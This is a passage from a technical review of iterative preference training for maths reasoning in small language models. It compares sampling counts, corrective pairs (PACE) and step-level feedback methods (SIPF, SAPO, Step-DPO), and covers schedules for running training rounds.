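| Samples per problem | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
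| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 21.7 ± 0.5 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.4 |
| 4 | 21.1 ± 0.8 | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 56.5 ± 0.2 |
| 8 | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 57.3 ± 0.4 | 56.9 ± 0.0 |
| 16 | 20.7 ± 0.3 | 57.8 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 0.2 |

Llama did best with two samples, although sixteen gave it three times as many pairs (16,241 against 5,246). With sixteen, its score also fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. Qwen3-4B did best with sixteen samples, and the number made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B. This fits the idea that weak models get more answers right by luck, but three models are too few to be sure.

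Some of Llama's winners were certainly bad. One problem asks for the integer part of √2 and the reciprocal of its decimal part, which is √2 + 1, or about 2.414. One of the sixteen-sample solutions breaks down into unrelated words and then ends with 2.414.

Another experiment, however, is evidence against lucky guesses as the main cause. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama on 5,000 pairs regardless of the number of samples, accuracy was 21.3% with two or four samples and 21.4% with eight or sixteen. They describe a drop at sixteen in the text, but their figures show none. If lucky guesses were the main cause, accuracy should have been lower with sixteen samples here too. The problem may instead be too much training, since three times as many pairs means three times as many updates per round.

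Rao and colleagues offer a second reason to avoid heavy sampling, which would hold even with a perfect verifier. To raise the success rate on a problem from a to some target t, the KL divergence between the new model and the old one on that problem must be at least

t log(t/a) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − a))

Raising the success rate on a problem to 50% requires a divergence of at least 0.14 if the model starts at one in four, and at least 0.73 if it starts at one in sixteen. Harder problems therefore require larger changes to the model. On MATH-500, Llama's measured divergence grew from 0.0031 with two samples to 0.0071 with sixteen. But the sixteen-sample run also had many more updates, which may explain some of the increase.

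Leaving out hard problems can also lower accuracy. When Min and colleagues removed the hard mathematics from their SFT data, their 32-billion-parameter model's average score on three tests fell from 62.0% to 56.8%.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that going from 10 to 30 samples in a single round raised Llama 3 8B's score from 56.0% to 58.8% on MBPP, a test of Python programming, and from 54.2% to 55.1% on BIRD, a test of database queries. A second round with 10 samples reached 58.8% on MBPP and 54.6% on BIRD. They conclude that extra rounds help more than extra samples, but the results on these two tests were about equal.

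### Correcting failures instead of sampling more

Rao and colleagues propose a cheaper way to learn from hard problems, called PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration). It never writes more than three solutions to a problem:

1. The model writes two solutions. If both are right, the script drops the problem. If one is right and one is wrong, they form an ordinary pair.
2. If both are wrong, the model sees one of its failed attempts together with the known answer, and writes a corrected solution.
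3. A filter removes the final answer from the correction. The model then completes the remaining reasoning without seeing the known answer, always choosing the most likely token. The correction survives only if this leads back to the known answer.
4. The surviving correction becomes the winner. The loser is whichever of the two failed attempts the model considers more likely.

Suppose the model's two attempts at Natalia's problem end in 144 and 24. The model receives the first attempt and the answer 72, and writes a solution that halves 48 where the first attempt doubled it. The filter removes the 72, so the model has to derive it again from "half of 48 is 24" and "add the two months".

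The filter can catch reasoning that the model has distorted to fit the answer. If a correction calculates half of 48 as 22 and then gives 72 without showing the addition, the model will probably add 48 and 22 correctly, get 70, and fail the check. But the filter removes only the final answer, so a false step such as "48 + 22 = 72" can stay in the text and lead the model to 72 again. Rao and colleagues show a correction to a problem on complex numbers that derives 2b = a and b = −1, then sets a to 2 instead of −2. This mistake cancels an earlier sign error, so the solution ends with the right answer.

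PACE averaged 22.2 ± 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, 57.5 ± 0.3 on Qwen3-4B and 57.6 ± 0.7 on Qwen3-8B, and processed each problem four to five times faster than sampling sixteen solutions. It is clearly faster, but the evidence for higher accuracy is weak. On Llama, PACE beat plain DPO with two samples by 0.5 points, which is within the spread between seeds. On Qwen3-4B, sixteen samples did slightly better than PACE, and four samples matched it while taking only about 20% longer.

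Llama is also a poor test of the corrections, because its training data included few of them. PACE produced 6,197 pairs per round for Llama and plain two-sample DPO produced 5,246, so corrections probably made up about 15% of the PACE data. For Qwen3-4B the counts were 10,717 and 3,479, which suggests corrections made up about two thirds. PACE beat two-sample DPO by 0.8 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.9 on Qwen3-8B, so the corrections seem to have helped the Qwen models.

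None of the three training runs lowered Llama's average score on four tests outside mathematics. The average was 53.5% before training, 54.8% with two samples, 54.0% with eight and 55.2% with PACE.

### What the corrections depend on

Rao and colleagues removed parts of PACE one at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full PACE | 22.2 |
| No corrections (plain DPO, two samples) | 21.7 |
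| No filter | 21.0 |
| Random wrong solutions as losers | 19.8 |
| Corrections written without seeing the failed attempt | 18.0 |
| SFT on the corrections alone | 11.0 |

Unfiltered corrections were worse than no corrections. When Llama was given only the known answer and not its failed attempt, training barely raised its score from 17.9%. SFT on the corrections left the model far worse than before training. Solutions written to fit a known answer are evidently risky to train on, and it matters both to filter them and to contrast them with real mistakes.

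The sizes of these effects are harder to trust. Rao and colleagues report no spread for them, and it is odd that changing how the model writes perhaps a seventh of its pairs could lower the result by four points.

They also tested the effect of wrong answers in the data by replacing 20% of the known answers with 0, which a model can easily reach by accident. The last column gives the noise hit rate, or how often sampling found a solution that matched the false 0.

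| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Noise hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2 samples | 20.0 | 19.1 | 16.8 | 12.7 | 4.3% |
| DPO, 16 samples | 19.5 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 19.1 | 28.1% |
| PACE | 18.3 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 20.4 | 4.9% |

The sixteen-sample run matched the false answers far more often than the two-sample run, as the theory predicts. Yet it finished 6.4 points above the two-sample run, which collapsed. Compared with training on clean answers, the final score fell by 1.6 points with sixteen samples, 1.8 with PACE and 9.0 with two samples. PACE still finished highest, but sampling fewer answers did not by itself protect a run. Rao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shortage of pairs, though the false answers cut the number of pairs in the two-sample run by only 11.8%. A run that rarely matches false answers can therefore still lose much of its score when they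 are present.

### How different should winner and loser be?

PACE is designed to make the winner resemble the loser. Rao and colleagues used a sentence encoder to compare the two answers in each of 1,000 PACE pairs and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The answers were less similar in pairs drawn from sixteen samples. They argue that a close match focuses training on the step where the solutions diverge, and the drop to 19.8% with random losers supports this.

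In theory, such pairs risk likelihood displacement, because lowering a loser's probability can also lower that of a similar winner. PACE uses plain DPO without the NLL term, and Rao and colleagues do not report what happened to the winners' probabilities. The similarity of 0.95 does not prove that displacement occurred, since a sentence encoder may rate any two solutions to the same problem as similar. Razin and colleagues predicted displacement with a score based on the trained model's own internal vectors.

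Li and colleagues also argue that similar pairs give a clearer signal, but in their experiments plain DPO often did worse than the SFT model it started from, particularly when the winner and loser were nearly the same text. On the Python problems of HumanEval, for example, Llama 3 8B scored 40.9% after SFT and 38.4% after DPO. Anyone using corrected pairs should at least track the winners' log-probability, and adding the NLL term seems a sensible precaution.

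The two answers in a pair can also be too different. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that pairing the answers a reward model scores highest and lowest gets less reliable as the number of samples grows. They trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chat data, using 5 to 200 samples per prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct got steadily worse with more samples, and none of the others improved consistently.

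To find a better pairing rule, one study took 200 samples per prompt and marked seven points in the scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. It trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best rejected answers were usually two standard deviations below the mean, and the best preferred answers were at or near the top. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing answers two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate of 48.2% on a chat benchmark, about 3 points more than pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Pairing answers only one standard deviation apart, at the top of the range, gave a win rate of 34.6%.

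Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss, possibly because they were too easy and the model overfitted. The worst of 200 answers is likely to be bad in some obvious way, so training the model to avoid it teaches it little.

Xiao and colleagues recommend a simpler version in which the winner is the best of all the samples and the loser is the worst of five random ones. If scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five lies on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the simpler version only roughly matches their best setting. Even so, results improved steadily as the number of samples grew to 200 on three of the four models, and to 100 on the fourth.

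A verifier that only marks answers right or wrong cannot identify the best or worst one, and picking at random from the right and wrong answers already avoids the extremes. Xiao and colleagues' warning therefore applies mainly to loops that use a reward model, such as Tu and colleagues'. The warning also comes from work on chat, where the answer a reward model scores highest may simply exploit the model's flaws. On GSM8K, Xiao and colleagues report only that their rule did not hurt performance.

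### Choosing pairs by the model's confidence

Other methods use the model's own uncertainty to choose pairs. Li and colleagues sample ten solutions from the current model and ten from the original model before SFT, all at a temperature of 0.7. Which pair they build depends on what the current model can do:

- If it sometimes solves the problem, they pair its right solution with its wrong one.
- If it fails but the original model succeeds, the original model's solution becomes the winner. This targets skills that SFT has damaged.
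- If the model has not learned the problem, the solution in the dataset becomes the winner.

Their loss also uses confidence, measured as the gap in probability between the two most likely next tokens. When the gap falls below 0.3, the loss reduces the weight of the next five tokens, because a model that has made a mistake tends to continue with high confidence.

After three rounds, Llama 3 8B averaged 57.4% over six tests, compared with 53.9% for plain DPO. About half of that gain came from HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 38.4% to 49.0%. The model had scored 59.2% on HumanEval before SFT, so this part of the gain recovered skill the model had lost. In mathematics, the method added 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH. Leaving out the pairs with dataset solutions lowered the mathematics average by only 0.1 points.

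Uncertainty estimates can also help remove pairs with doubtful labels. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate estimator to judge whether a pair is reliable. It uses Monte Carlo dropout, which means running the estimator several times with random parts switched off and treating disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. The paper reports substantial gains for iterative preference training. The method is meant for labels from a reward model, which may assign wrong labels with high confidence, and seems less necessary when a script checks answers against known ones.

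Min and colleagues select pairs by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the model. It equals e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a text whose tokens each had a 50% probability has a perplexity of 2. They choose correct solutions with high perplexity as winners and wrong solutions with low perplexity as losers. Training then concentrates on correct solutions the model rarely generates and wrong ones it is likely to generate.

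This rule could also favour bad winners. The solution that turned into unrelated words before reaching 2.414 would have a very high perplexity, so selecting by perplexity is only safe after a filter has removed gibberish. Min and colleagues applied such a filter, but they also kept sampling each hard problem, up to 20 times, until a right answer appeared, and lucky guesses are most common under those conditions.

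Min and colleagues' results do not settle whether the rule works. Four versions of DPO with these pairs averaged between 52.6% and 61.0% on three tests, one of which was the tiny AIME24, and they say that their results fluctuate from run to run. They did not compare selection by perplexity with random selection, so pairing a random right solution with a random wrong one remains the simplest choice with direct evidence on small models.

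## Feedback on individual reasoning steps

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives every step of a solution the same mark. When the answer is wrong, training penalises the correct steps along with the mistake. When a solution reaches the right answer by luck, training rewards its faulty steps too. Feedback on individual steps could fix both problems, but it requires a way to tell which steps are good.

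### One mistake in five steps

Suppose Natalia then sells each clip for $3, pays $36 for materials, and splits the rest equally with two friends. Each of the three should get $60. The table shows a solution that goes wrong at step four, where the model adds the cost instead of subtracting it. It also shows how two kinds of training affect each step.

| Step | Whole-answer pair | Step-level pair |
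|---|---|---|
| 1. Half of 48 is 24 | Less likely | Part of the prompt |
| 2. 48 + 24 = 72 | Less likely | Part of the prompt |
| 3. 72 × $3 = $216 | Less likely | Part of the prompt |
| 4. $216 + $36 = $252 | Less likely | Less likely |
| 5. $252 ÷ 3 = $84 | Less likely | Not used |

If the steps are equally long, four fifths of the text that whole-answer training makes less likely contains no new mistake. This includes step five, which correctly divides a wrong number.

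The damage is smaller than the table suggests, because the winner usually contains similar steps, which training makes more likely. If the winner repeated the first three steps word for word, their gradients would cancel exactly. Separately sampled solutions rarely match that closely, so the correct steps mostly add noise. According to *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), wrong solutions may share long correct beginnings with right ones, which makes credit assigned to whole answers a weak signal.

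Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the problem and the correct steps before the first error as the prompt. The winner and loser are single next steps, here "$216 − $36 = $180" and "$216 + $36 = $252", and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Lai and colleagues used GPT-4 to find the first wrong step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several related methods, including MCTS-DPO, which finds pairs by searching a tree of possible steps, and Step-KTO, which combines feedback on steps and final answers.

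### Estimating a step's value by finishing the solution

A model can estimate how good a step is without human step labels, as long as it has the correct final answer. It completes the solution many times from that step, and the share of completions that reach the correct answer is the step's estimated value. If seven of eight completions from the end of step three reach the correct answer of $60, but only one of eight from the end of step four does, the value falls from 0.875 to 0.125, which locates the mistake in step four.

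A correct step can have a low value. *Full-Step-DPO* gives an example in which Mike buys speakers and tires but decides not to buy three CDs. One model correctly calculates that the CDs would have cost $13.74, then wrongly adds this to Mike's spending. A process reward model gave the CD calculation a score of 0.36, probably because solutions that include it tend to go wrong. The same calculation scored 0.74 in a solution stating that Mike "would have spent" the money.

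The main drawback is the amount of computation required. In an example from *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 problems with ten solutions each and eight steps per solution require 800,000 completions at one completion per step. Generating eight completions per step raises the total to 6.4 million.

Completions from later steps are shorter, which slightly reduces the amount of text to generate. For a solution with eight steps of equal length, one completion from every step adds up to the length of 3.5 full solutions. With eight completions from every step, labelling the steps takes about 28 times as much generation as writing the solution.

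### Using step scores to choose whole solutions

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*, used step values to choose pairs of whole solutions. They tested their method, SIPF, on TinyLlama-v1.1, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, which have roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each of the three rounds has four steps:

1. The small model samples varied solutions to each problem.
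2. A simulator, which is a separate language model, completes some of these solutions eight times from every step. A step counts as correct if enough completions succeed.
3. These labels train a process reward model, which then scores every step of all the solutions.
4. A script pairs solutions whose average step scores differ by more than a set margin, and training on the pairs restarts from the original pretrained model.

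The training uses odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. If P(y) is the model's probability of solution y, in practice averaged over its tokens, the odds are P(y)/(1 − P(y)). A probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4, for example. The loss is

loss = −log P(w) − λ log σ( log( odds(w)/odds(l) ) )

The first term is ordinary SFT on the winner, and the second widens the gap between winner and loser. A weight λ of about 0.1 worked best. ORPO is thus more like DPO with the NLL term than plain DPO, and it saves the memory a frozen reference model would use.

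The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. "DPO with NLL term" is Pang and colleagues' method, which Chen, Wang and Zhang ran for one round.

| Training | TinyLlama-v1.1 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | 13.75 | 31.54 |
| DPO, whole-answer labels | 7.43 | 27.98 |
| DPO, step scores | 9.63 | 28.35 |
| DPO with NLL term, one round | 14.25 | 37.91 |
| SIPF without step scores, one round | 15.24 | 37.83 |
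| SIPF, one round | 16.22 | 38.15 |
| SIPF, three rounds | 18.57 | 43.97 |

The choice of loss mattered much more than the kind of feedback. In the first round, step scores added 1.0 point for TinyLlama and 0.3 points (about four test problems) for Gemma. Plain DPO stayed below SFT even with step scores.

Step scores may matter more in later rounds. When Chen, Wang and Zhang ran both versions of SIPF for more rounds, the version with whole-answer labels peaked and then declined, while the version with step scores kept improving. Results on MBPP's Python problems were less consistent. Gemma rose from 29.8% with SFT to 33.7% after three rounds, but Phi-1.5 peaked at 38.2% in the second round, just below the 38.4% it reached with STaR.

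SIPF is also less self-contained than its name suggests. For mathematics, the simulator and the process reward model were both 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models already good at the subject. The small models wrote the solutions, but a larger model's abilities influenced the step labels, which may explain some of the gain. The paper acknowledges that the overhead is significant but doesn't report total compute.

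### How SAPO cuts the cost of finding errors

SAPO uses the small model to check its own steps, and greatly reduces the number of checks. A process reward model, which starts as a copy of the small model, first scores every step. The largest drop in score between neighbouring steps marks the suspected first error. The small model then completes the solution several times from just before the suspected step and several times from just after it.

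Suppose the scores in the five-step solution are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.20. The score drops most at step four, so SAPO predicts that the first error is there. If some completions from the end of step three succeed and all those from the end of step four fail, SAPO keeps its prediction. If some completions from step four succeed, the error must come later, and SAPO relabels step four as correct. If all completions from step three fail, the error came earlier, and SAPO relabels step three as wrong. SAPO then trains the next process reward model on the corrected labels and the completions.

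SAPO therefore checks two positions per solution, regardless of length. For an eight-step solution, checking every step means checking eight positions, while a binary search, which repeatedly halves the stretch that could contain the error, checks about three. In practice, SAPO's labelling took a third to a half as much computation and time as checking every step, and about the same as binary search or slightly less. SAPO also reduced the labelling work by checking solutions to only 800 of the GSM8K problems in each round.

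Chen, Zheng and colleagues ran three rounds on two consumer graphics cards. SAPO also uses ORPO on pairs of whole solutions. The table compares GSM8K accuracy after training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | 34.2 | 22.1 | 39.1 |
| Repeated SFT on right solutions | 40.8 | 29.0 | 48.7 |
| DPO with NLL term | 41.6 | 29.3 | 45.4 |
| GRPO | 46.2 | 26.5 | 44.7 |
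| SAPO, whole-answer labels only | 40.7 | 32.8 | not reported |
| SAPO | 41.6 | 34.2 | 49.7 |

Step feedback added 0.9 points for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama compared with the same method using whole-answer labels. SAPO matched DPO with the NLL term on Qwen and beat it by 4 to 5 points on the other two models. On MBPP, SAPO led that method by at most half a point on any model. GRPO did best on Qwen, even though it trained only small add-on weights there, while SAPO updated the whole model.

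SAPO's guesses about the first error were often poor. The process reward model's labels disagreed with the small model's own checks on 55% to 60% of GSM8K solutions after the first round, and on 51% to 55% after the third. Each check corrects only the label of a neighbouring step, so many labels probably remained wrong. Replacing the guesses with randomly chosen steps lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama, so part of the benefit seems to come from having any step labels, even randomly placed ones.

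### Putting the steps into the loss

SIPF and SAPO still raise or lower the probability of whole solutions, so correct steps in a losing solution take some of the penalty. *Full-Step-DPO* changes the loss function to weight each step by its score, giving more weight to high-scoring steps in winning solutions and to low-scoring steps in losing ones. If r is a step's score, its weight in a losing solution is proportional to e^(−γr), with γ set to 0.5.

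If the first three steps of Natalia's wrong solution score 0.95 and the last two score 0.1, each of the first three gets 17% of the weight and each of the last two gets 25%. This is fairly close to equal weighting. With scores between 0 and 1, no step can get more than 1.65 times the weight of another.

To label steps with little computation, the method samples 32 solutions per problem and marks every step of a solution as right or wrong according to its final answer. Each solution counts as one completion from each of its own steps, so the labels carry some information about individual steps despite the resemblance to the original credit problem. A single completion makes a very noisy label, but the process reward model averages out some of the noise by learning from many similar steps. Building the training data took 8.5 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip. Adding more completions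 per step took much more computation and changed accuracy by only about one point when the process reward model picked the best of 15 solutions.

The table gives accuracy on MATH after one round for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already been through SFT.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
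| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

On GSM8K, Full-Step-DPO improved the four models by 1.0 to 3.7 points. Its large gains over plain DPO are hard to interpret, because plain DPO collapsed on Qwen2-7B and a mild reweighting of steps seems unlikely to explain a 35-point difference. Its lead over Step-DPO, 0.3 to 3.2 points on MATH, is a better guide to the method's benefit.

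Qwen2-7B also supplied the process reward model for all four models, so only its own gains, 1.5 points on MATH and 1.0 on GSM8K, were fully self-supervised. The two weakest models gained the most, perhaps because they were learning from a stronger model's scores.

A second approach is to branch solutions as the model writes them, so that the winner and loser share the same beginning. *SPPD* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen2.5-7B build a tree for each of 10,000 problems, with two possible continuations at each branch and 64 passes through the tree. In one pair, the model is calculating 64² − 36² as (64 + 36)(64 − 36). The winning step finds the sum, 100, and the difference, 28. The losing step multiplies them and gets 1,400 instead of 2,800. An outside process reward model scored the winning step 0.934 and the losing step 0.258.

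SPPD also sets a larger target gap in implicit reward when the scores differ more. On MATH-500, the model scored 64.4% after SFT, 68.2% after whole-answer DPO, and 71.0% after step-level training. Step-level training without the adjustable gap reached 69.6%, so the step-level pairs alone added 1.4 points, or seven problems. The step-level stage was extra training on top of whole-answer DPO, and more whole-answer DPO might have helped too. A second pass through the whole procedure reached 72.2%. Yi and colleagues never update their process reward model, which they name as a limitation.

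Larger gains appear in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, which ran four rounds on models first trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. The table compares whole-answer DPO with Step-DPO on the same problems and omits the paper's main method, which adds a separate planner.

| Model | MATH-500, DPO | MATH-500, Step-DPO | AIME24, DPO | AIME24, Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
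| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.5 | 81.4 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.4 | 88.5 | 36.0 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 | 82.4 | 32.4 | 42.6 |

These solutions are thousands of tokens long, whereas a GSM8K solution has a few short steps. Credit should be harder to assign in long solutions, which may be why step-level pairs helped more here. However, ten to twelve points on AIME24 is only three or four problems. GRPO did about as well as Step-DPO overall.

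### What does the model learn from a pair?

All these methods assume that the model learns from differences in the correctness of answers or steps. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested this assumption on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia. They used the smaller Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 problems to build four sets of pairs, one for each combination of right or wrong winner and right or wrong loser, and ran DPO once on each set.

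All four sets improved the model, even the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when the preferred response was right and the rejected one wrong, and to 71.9% when both were wrong. The sets differ by only 1.1 points, so their order could partly be due to chance, but it seems clear that much of the gain did not depend on whether the final answer was right.

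This appears to conflict with Tu and colleagues' experiment, in which swapping the winner and loser in many pairs sharply reduced accuracy. However, the pairs were very different. Tu and colleagues used the model's own solutions and chose pairs with a clear difference in quality, whereas Nemotron-8B learned from another model's solutions.

To find out what else the model might be learning, Lee and colleagues had a large language model rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

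- whether it uses the facts of the problem correctly
- whether its overall plan makes sense
- whether each step follows from the one before (step coherence)
- whether its calculations are accurate
- whether it avoids irrelevant material

They then trained on the pairs with the largest difference in each quality. Selecting by step coherence helped most consistently. On hard mathematics, training on 5,000 selected pairs gave an accuracy within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500. This result isn't compared with training on 5,000 random pairs, so 5,000 pairs may be partly enough however they are chosen, and selection may not explain all of the reduction in data.

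The finding supports step-level feedback by suggesting that a preference pair carries information about reasoning beyond the final answer. It may apply less strongly to self-generated data, because two solutions from the same model will usually be closer in quality than the pairs in this test. The winners here came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the losers from a 3-billion-parameter one, and their average coherence ratings differed by two points out of five.

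### Noise, step boundaries and equal compute

Step values are least reliable on problems that a small model rarely solves, which is where they would be most useful. If the model reaches the right answer only 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight completions fail 43% of the time, and the step is judged wrong. If it reaches the right answer 5% of the time after a mistake, at least one of eight completions succeeds 34% of the time. SAPO would then accept the mistake, because it counts a step as correct after a single success.

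Requiring a minimum difference in value doesn't necessarily remove this noise. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* estimates each step's value from eight completions and keeps a pair if the winner's value is at least about 1.5 times the loser's. If the estimates were plain counts of successes, three against two would be enough, and two equally good steps with a true value of 25% would pass this test 73% of the time. The paper weights the completions in a more elaborate way, so the real rate may differ.

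Several experiments have tested how much a weak model's noise matters. Chen, Wang and Zhang had people mark the steps of 791 GSM8K solutions, then compared process reward models built from different language models. The one built from TinyLlama judged 67.0% of steps correctly, compared with 87.6% for the one built from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 was about as good as an 8-billion-parameter one at telling whether a partial solution could still succeed. On AIME24 and a set of graduate-level science questions, the small model was too weak for this, so the researchers had each model complete its own solutions. Size seems to matter less than whether the model can solve the problems.

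Researchers have studied where to place step boundaries much less. A worked solution to a GSM8K problem usually has one calculation per line, but a long chain of thought may include an idea that is abandoned and later resumed. The same paper used the much larger DeepSeek-V3 to divide its training solutions into steps and, in a separate test, split them at blank lines. None of these experiments measures how the choice of boundary affects accuracy. Steps that are too long bring back the credit assignment problem, while very short ones greatly increase the number of steps to evaluate and may mean little on their own.

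The most important open question is whether step-level feedback would still outperform whole-answer DPO at equal compute. The comparisons above use the same training problems for both methods but don't equalize the amount of text generated. In the four-round experiment, whole-answer DPO used four solutions per problem. Step-DPO examined four steps per problem, with two candidates for each step and eight completions from each candidate, for a total of 64 completions per problem. Even if the average completion is half as long as a full solution, that much extra generation would let whole-answer DPO cover nine times as many problems. A smaller model generated many of the completions, which narrows the compute gap for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but not for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

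## Running the rounds and knowing when to stop

Each round trains the model that will generate the next round's data, so both good and bad decisions carry forward. Most of the gain usually comes in the first round or two. Later rounds take about as much compute but add less, and some make the model worse.

### The loop as an algorithm

Before the first round, set aside about 1,000 problems for checking progress, and never train on them. Call the starting model M(0). Round t turns model M(t−1) into model M(t):

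1. M(t−1) writes N solutions to every training problem, at a temperature chosen for that round.
2. The verifier marks each solution right or wrong.
3. A script deletes duplicates and solutions over the length limit. It then drops every problem that lacks either a right or a wrong solution.
4. The script builds up to K pairs from each remaining problem.
5. A frozen copy of M(t−1) becomes the reference model.
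6. Training starts from M(t−1) and lowers the DPO loss on the pairs, with or without the NLL term. It saves a copy of the model at regular intervals.
7. The saved copy that solves the most held-out problems becomes M(t).
8. The loop either returns to step 1 or stops and keeps the best model from any round.

Pang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out GSM8K problems to choose the number of training updates, then retrained with those problems included. This makes full use of a small dataset, but leaves no held-out problems for judging the next round. They also discarded each round's pairs after using them, but suggest that keeping them might help.

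A round needs little training. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, tested their model every 50 updates and usually found the best checkpoint after 150 to 600 updates of 32 pairs each. With 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round, that is at most about one pass through the data.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, has to be very low. At 1 × 10⁻⁶, the model's reasoning collapsed after a few updates. Rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked, and Tu and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the safe range is not far below the rate that caused the collapse.

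### What to carry from one round to the next

Xiong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the choices made between rounds. Their models solve problems by writing Python code and reading its output, and training excludes that output from the loss. The table shows results for Gemma-1.1-7B, which had already learned the format through SFT. The standard run used a β of 0.1 and a new reference model each round.

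| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Standard run, round 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| Standard run, round 2 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Standard run, round 3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Original reference model kept throughout | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| β of 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| β of 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Samples from the current model only | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| NLL term added | 81.7 | 49.5 |

**The reference model.** Renewing the reference model clearly helped, and the formula for the ideal model suggests why. With a fixed reference, the ideal model is the same in every round. When each round's model becomes the next reference, the reward is applied again each round, so three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the β. Suppose the model solves Natalia's problem half the time, β is 1, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The ideal success rate stays at 73% with a fixed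 reference, but rises from 73% to 88% to 95% over three rounds with a renewed one.

The formula doesn't explain why three rounds with a fixed reference performed worse than a single standard round. It also doesn't account for the drawback of renewing the reference, which is that nothing then keeps the model near its starting point. Xiong and colleagues expect this to suit mathematics, where the reward is accurate, but warn that weaker regularisation can hurt performance on other tasks.

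A β that works well for a single round of DPO can be a bad choice for three. A β of 0.01 let the model drift furthest and produced the largest gain in the first round, but the model's solutions quickly became too alike, and later rounds added little. A β of 0.5 restricted each round too much.

**Old samples.** In the standard run, 20 of the 30 solutions to each problem came from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. When all 30 came from the current model, MATH accuracy stopped improving in the third round. Mixing in older samples is an easy fix, since it only requires keeping the previous model.

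With the NLL term, accuracy peaked in the second round and finished lower. This seems to contradict Pang and colleagues, who found the term essential, but their model had no prior SFT on the task. When Xiong and colleagues cut SFT to 100 updates, one round of DPO reached 57.8% on GSM8K without the term and 61.0% with it. It may therefore be worth using the term while the model is still learning the task, and testing a run without it once the model has learned the task.

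**New or old problems.** Xiong and colleagues split 60,000 problems into three sets and used one per round, although many of the problems were reworded from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) similarly split 790,000 problems into parts of about 160,000, because training on all of them in one round makes it harder to keep the model from drifting.

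Neither paper compares new problems with reused ones, and a larger set does not guarantee a better result. Tu and colleagues reused 8,000 problems for six rounds and averaged 48.2% on five mathematics tests. RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1* started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and averaged 47.0%. It used about 200,000 problems, by Tu and colleagues' count. It averaged 51.8% when the model had SFT before DPO, so the starting point made more difference here than the number of problems.

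### Three schedules

Three well-documented systems make these choices differently, though all of them reuse the same problems in every round. They are Pang and colleagues' Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, Wang and colleagues' DPO-augmented self-training, and Tu and colleagues' six-round model, DPO-VP.

| | Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization | DPO-augmented self-training | DPO-VP |
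|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 70B | Flan-T5-Large | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Problems | 7,500 from GSM8K | 6,700 from GSM8K | 8,000 from MATH |
| Training in each round | DPO with NLL term | DPO, then SFT | DPO |
| Next round starts from | The last model | The base model, retrained by SFT | The last model |
| Rounds | 4 | 3 | 6 |
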